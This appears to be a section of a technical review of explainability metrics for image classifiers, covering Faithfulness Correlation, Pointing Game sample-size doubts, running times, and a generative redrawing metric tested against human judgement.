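A third faithfulness score, *Faithfulness Correlation*, showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). It hides small random sets of pixels and compares the fall in the class score with the heatmap's values for those pixels. The methods' average scores all lay between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues point out that these differences are tiny compared with the variation between images (standard deviation about 0.23).

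However, that variation should mostly cancel out over the 1,000 photographs reported in the paper. The average of 1,000 such values has a standard error of about 0.007, so a range from −0.072 to 0.085 would be far too wide to be noise. With 50 photographs, the standard error would be 0.033, and noise would produce about the range the researchers found.

The Pointing Game scores also suggest a smaller sample. For five of the eight networks, 53 of the 55 scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 photographs. If the sample was that small, a score of 0.90 would have a standard error of about four percentage points. That is enough to change the ranking of methods with similar scores, so the true agreement between networks could be higher than 0.35. Grad-CAM's sharp drop on EfficientViT-B2 is much too large to be sampling error, and the measurement with exact outlines confirms the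 drop.

The differences in running time are less open to doubt. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.03, so 1,000 heatmaps take about three hours with occlusion and about 30 seconds with Grad-CAM. Occlusion's scores were not consistently better, despite its longer running time.

### Redrawing regions instead of deleting them

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) handles unnatural images differently from ROAR, by leaving the network unchanged and making the removal look natural. An image generator redraws the regions that a heatmap ranks highest as the network's second choice of class. If the network's first choice is "husky" and its second is "wolf", the generator gets the prompt "wolf", and the heatmap scores only if the network then answers "wolf". In an ordinary deletion test, any new answer may count,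 including "jigsaw puzzle", which a network can easily give for a photograph with missing pieces.

The researchers measured how far each test separates real heatmap methods from random maps, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a ResNet-50, redrawing gave 0.49, and three ordinary kinds of removal (deleting, blurring and filling with the average colour) gave between 0.22 and 0.43. For VGG, redrawing gave 0.55 and the others between 0.10 and 0.42. On a vision transformer, blurring and average colour did about as well as redrawing. The measure doesn't distinguish between scores above and below those of random maps, so a test that placed every real method far below random maps would also get a high value.

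The new test also changed which method came first on the convolutional networks. It was SmoothGrad with all three ordinary kinds of removal, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad with redrawing. Cohen and colleagues suspect that unnatural images had raised the scores of SmoothGrad's scattered maps, because removing scattered pixels disrupts a network's predictions even when the pixels don't matter.

SmoothGrad came first in ordinary deletion tests, did no better than random pixels in ROAR, and had the best average rank in the Pointing Game of August 2026. All three studies included a ResNet-50, so differences between networks can't be the only reason the results differ.

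Redrawing is also biased, however, in favour of compact heatmaps. The generator handles isolated pixels poorly, so Cohen and colleagues first reduce every heatmap to patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but a compact map still leaves more room to draw a convincing wolf than a scattered one does. A large enough region might even produce the answer "wolf" when it had nothing to do with the answer "husky", because the generator can add a wolf to the background. The researchers therefore never redraw more than half of the image, but the same thing could happen with smaller regions. The test also works only for classes that the generator draws recognisably, which for the ResNet-50 were 661 of ImageNet's 1,000.

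To compare the tests with people's judgement, Cohen and colleagues picked photographs for which the new test and an older one rated different heatmaps best. They showed both heatmaps to 22 people, who chose the one that better fitted the photograph and the network's answer. Across 656 responses, people overwhelmingly chose the heatmap that the new test rated best, and they agreed closely with each other.

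The study measures only plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, although the researchers present the result as evidence that one test can capture both plausibility and faithfulness. Participants saw the photograph and the answer but had no information about what the network had used. If it had recognised the husky by the snow, most of them would presumably still have chosen a heatmap that highlighted the dog. Repeating the study with networks known to rely on such a shortcut would show whether people prefer heatmaps that match what the network used or ones that just highlight the object.
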